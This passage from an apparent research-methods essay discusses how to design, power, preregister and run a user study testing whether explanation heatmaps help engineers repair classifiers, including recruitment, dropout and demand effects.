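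Each engineer could instead repair two classifiers, one with heatmaps and one without. With the same correlation, 14 people in total would be enough. *SoK* (Ortloff, Tiefenau and Smith, 2023) recommends considering such designs because developers are hard to recruit. It also suggests planned interim analyses, which allow a study to stop early if the effect is large.

Testing every participant both with and without explanations is risky. Someone who has seen a heatmap highlight a date stamp will look for similar cues in the next classifier, even without heatmaps. Participants will also realise what the researchers are comparing. Using separate groups avoids both problems but requires more participants.

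### Recruiting engineers and keeping them

Sun and colleagues received 43 responses to their screening survey, so a similar effort might not produce 56 suitable engineers. Computer science students would be easier to find, but the results might not apply to people who maintain models for a living.

Participants may also dislike being in the control group. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had this problem when it asked experienced developers to do some of their work without AI tools. More developers than before refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and one completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse. It is now considering shorter sessions, higher pay and fixed tasks.

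The repair study already has short sessions and a fixed task. At $150 an hour, two hours with each of 56 engineers would cost $16,800. Few engineers are likely to refuse to work without heatmaps, but many might object to working without a coding agent. An agent with access to the model could produce heatmaps for the control group or find the stamp itself, so the researchers should either exclude agents or give both groups the same agent without access to the model.

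Some people will still leave early, so the main analysis should include everyone in their assigned group, using the unrevised model's score for those who submit nothing. If 15% of each group drops out, an average benefit of three points shrinks to 2.55, and the study needs at least 39 people per group. Excluding dropouts would allow a smaller study but could bias the comparison, as it may have in EXMOS.

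### Novelty and demand effects

The appeal of a new tool can fade with use, as *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) describes, so an experiment that measures only first use may overestimate the lasting benefit. It may also underestimate that benefit if people need time to learn what the tool can do.

A practice session on an unrelated classifier reduces both effects. *From Perception to Action* (2026), a study of chatbot interfaces, let participants explore the tool without time pressure before recording any data. A second session a month later, with a different planted fault, would better test whether the benefit lasts. It would also show whether heatmaps help with anything besides date stamps.

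Demand effects occur when participants guess what the researchers hope to find and behave accordingly. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) cites a test with more than 12,000 people in which revealing the hypothesis did not change the results, so the risk may be smaller than researchers often assume. But engineers talking to the person who built the tool are under more pressure than anonymous participants. The team can reduce this pressure by having someone else run the sessions and by telling participants only that they are testing one version of an editing tool. Another precaution, described in *Asking Questions the Right Way* (2026), is to have participants complete their ratings before discussing the results with a researcher.

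Expectations alone may not change how well people perform. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) told 28 students that an ordinary computer mouse had AI support. The students expected to perform better, but their measured performance and their ratings of workload and usability did not change significantly. But an earlier study, *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), found that people rated their own performance more highly after using a sham AI system. In the repair study, the software should record how long each person actively works, in case one group tries harder.

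### Decisions to register in advance

With several arms, three test sets and ratings of attention, the team could easily find some result that favours heatmaps. Before the first session, it should therefore publicly register one main outcome, the difference in accuracy between the two groups of engineers when the stamp is independent of the label. It should also register the sample size, the rules for excluding people and the smallest difference that would matter in practice. The team can still report other results, labelled as secondary or exploratory, along with any departures from the plan.

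Choosing one main comparison also reduces the number of participants needed. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) tested several hypotheses, so it lowered its significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0125 and needed 244 people across four groups. At the lower threshold, the repair study would need about 40 engineers per group instead of 28.

A null result is informative if researchers register the smallest important difference in advance. With 28 people per group and a standard deviation of four points, the 95% confidence interval extends about 2.1 points on either side of the observed difference. If the two groups score the same, the data are evidence against a benefit of three points but not against a benefit of one or two.

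### When a small qualitative study is better

A team that has just built a prototype probably shouldn't start with this experiment. The team may not know whether engineers understand the heatmaps or which editing tools they need, and changes to the prototype would soon make a precise measurement out of date.

A few long sessions with engineers thinking aloud are better at this stage. If a problem affects 20% of engineers, the chance that at least one of 12 participants encounters it is

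$$1-0.8^{12}\approx93\%$$

Twelve people are enough to reveal most common problems, but more than half of studies that size would miss a problem that affects one engineer in 20. For qualitative studies, Caine recommends adding participants until new ones provide no new relevant information, a point called saturation. Researchers cannot know in advance how many participants they will need, so they should explain how they decided to stop.

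Small studies are also suitable when specialists are too scarce for an experiment, such as the few engineers who maintain a medical model. Researchers can describe what each person noticed, tried and misunderstood, and how the revised models behaved. Adding a significance test does not make such a study an experiment. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found 21 purely quantitative studies with 16 or fewer participants, only six of which acknowledged the sample size as a limitation.
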